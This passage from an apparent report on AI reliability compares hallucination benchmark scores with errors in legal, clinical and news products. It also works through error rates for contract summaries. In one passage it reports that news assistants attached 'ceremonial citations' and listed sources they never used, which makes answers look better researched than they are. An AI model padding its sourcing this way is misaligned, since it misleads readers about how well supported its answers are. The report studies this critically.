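Finally, benchmark scores don't measure what happens after a model answers. In real use, a careful reader can catch an error before it does harm, but many readers don't check. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. BBC research cited in the news study found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

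### What a product can add

Some of these differences favour products. A bare model answering a legal question from memory cannot look up a recent judgment, but a product can search a database, show the passage it relied on and send the draft to a person for approval. The legal tools in the Stanford study made fewer errors than GPT-4 for this reason.

The top entry on Harvey's benchmark may be another example. Artificial Analysis marks one entry on its charts as having an integrated legal search index. That entry appears to be Astra for Law 6.2, which scored 5.8 points more than the general GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is about seven tasks out of 120, which could be due to chance. OpenAI may also have trained or instructed the legal version differently, so the search index may not explain all of it.

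In the clinical notes study, better prompts and workflows reduced major errors without any change to the model. A hospital that tests and adjusts its own system in this way could do better than a benchmark score for the model alone would suggest.

Links and citations are a less reliable safeguard. The news assistants supplied many, but the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations" that don't support the claims they are attached to. For one question about the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. A long list of sources can make an answer look well researched and discourage readers from checking it.

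Human review also has limits. The trained annotators described earlier had been asked to look for errors, but working alone they labelled only about 77% of sentences correctly. A busy lawyer who has already read dozens of accurate summaries that day will probably miss more errors. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the document well enough to notice what is missing.

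### Whether benchmark scores predict reliability

Researchers could test whether a better benchmark score means fewer errors at work by putting a dozen models with known scores into the same product and having people count the serious errors each makes on the same job. None of the studies above does this. They cover few models, and the products differ in search, instructions and settings as well as in the model.

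In the news study, the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% on FACTS Grounding and GPT-4o scored 78.8%, apparently on the same version of the test. Even so, the journalists found the two products about equally accurate and Gemini's sourcing three times as bad as ChatGPT's. Two products can't establish a general rule, but they do show that a good score for staying within a supplied document doesn't guarantee that a product will find the right documents or link to them.

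Scores seem more useful for predicting results on similar tasks. OpenAI's recent models have the highest accuracy on MLCR-AA and the fewest material hallucinations on Harvey's benchmark, even though the first uses medical records and the second uses legal files. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate on MLCR-AA but ranks 13th on Harvey's benchmark, so a model's overall ranking is less consistent across the two tests than its tendency to avoid false statements.

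### Ten faulty documents in 500

Suppose a law firm has a model summarise 500 contracts, and 2% of its summaries contain an error. The expected number of faulty summaries is

500 × 0.02 = 10.

The actual number of faulty summaries could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance. The rate doesn't show which summaries are faulty, and checking a small sample won't find most of them. If ten are faulty, someone who checks 50 summaries at random will find one on average and has about a one in three chance of finding none.

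A detector can narrow the search. One that catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would flag about 33 of the 500, of which 8 would be faulty. A reviewer could then reread 33 summaries instead of 500, but would miss the other two faulty ones.

The error rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Correcting a party's misspelled address in all ten summaries, at £20 each, would cost £200. Another model might make only two errors in 500 summaries (0.4%), but one could be the omission of a clause that lets the largest customer cancel if the company is sold. A buyer who relied on that summary could lose far more than £200. The firm would do better to have a lawyer check the change-of-ownership clause in all 500 contracts than reread 50 summaries in full.
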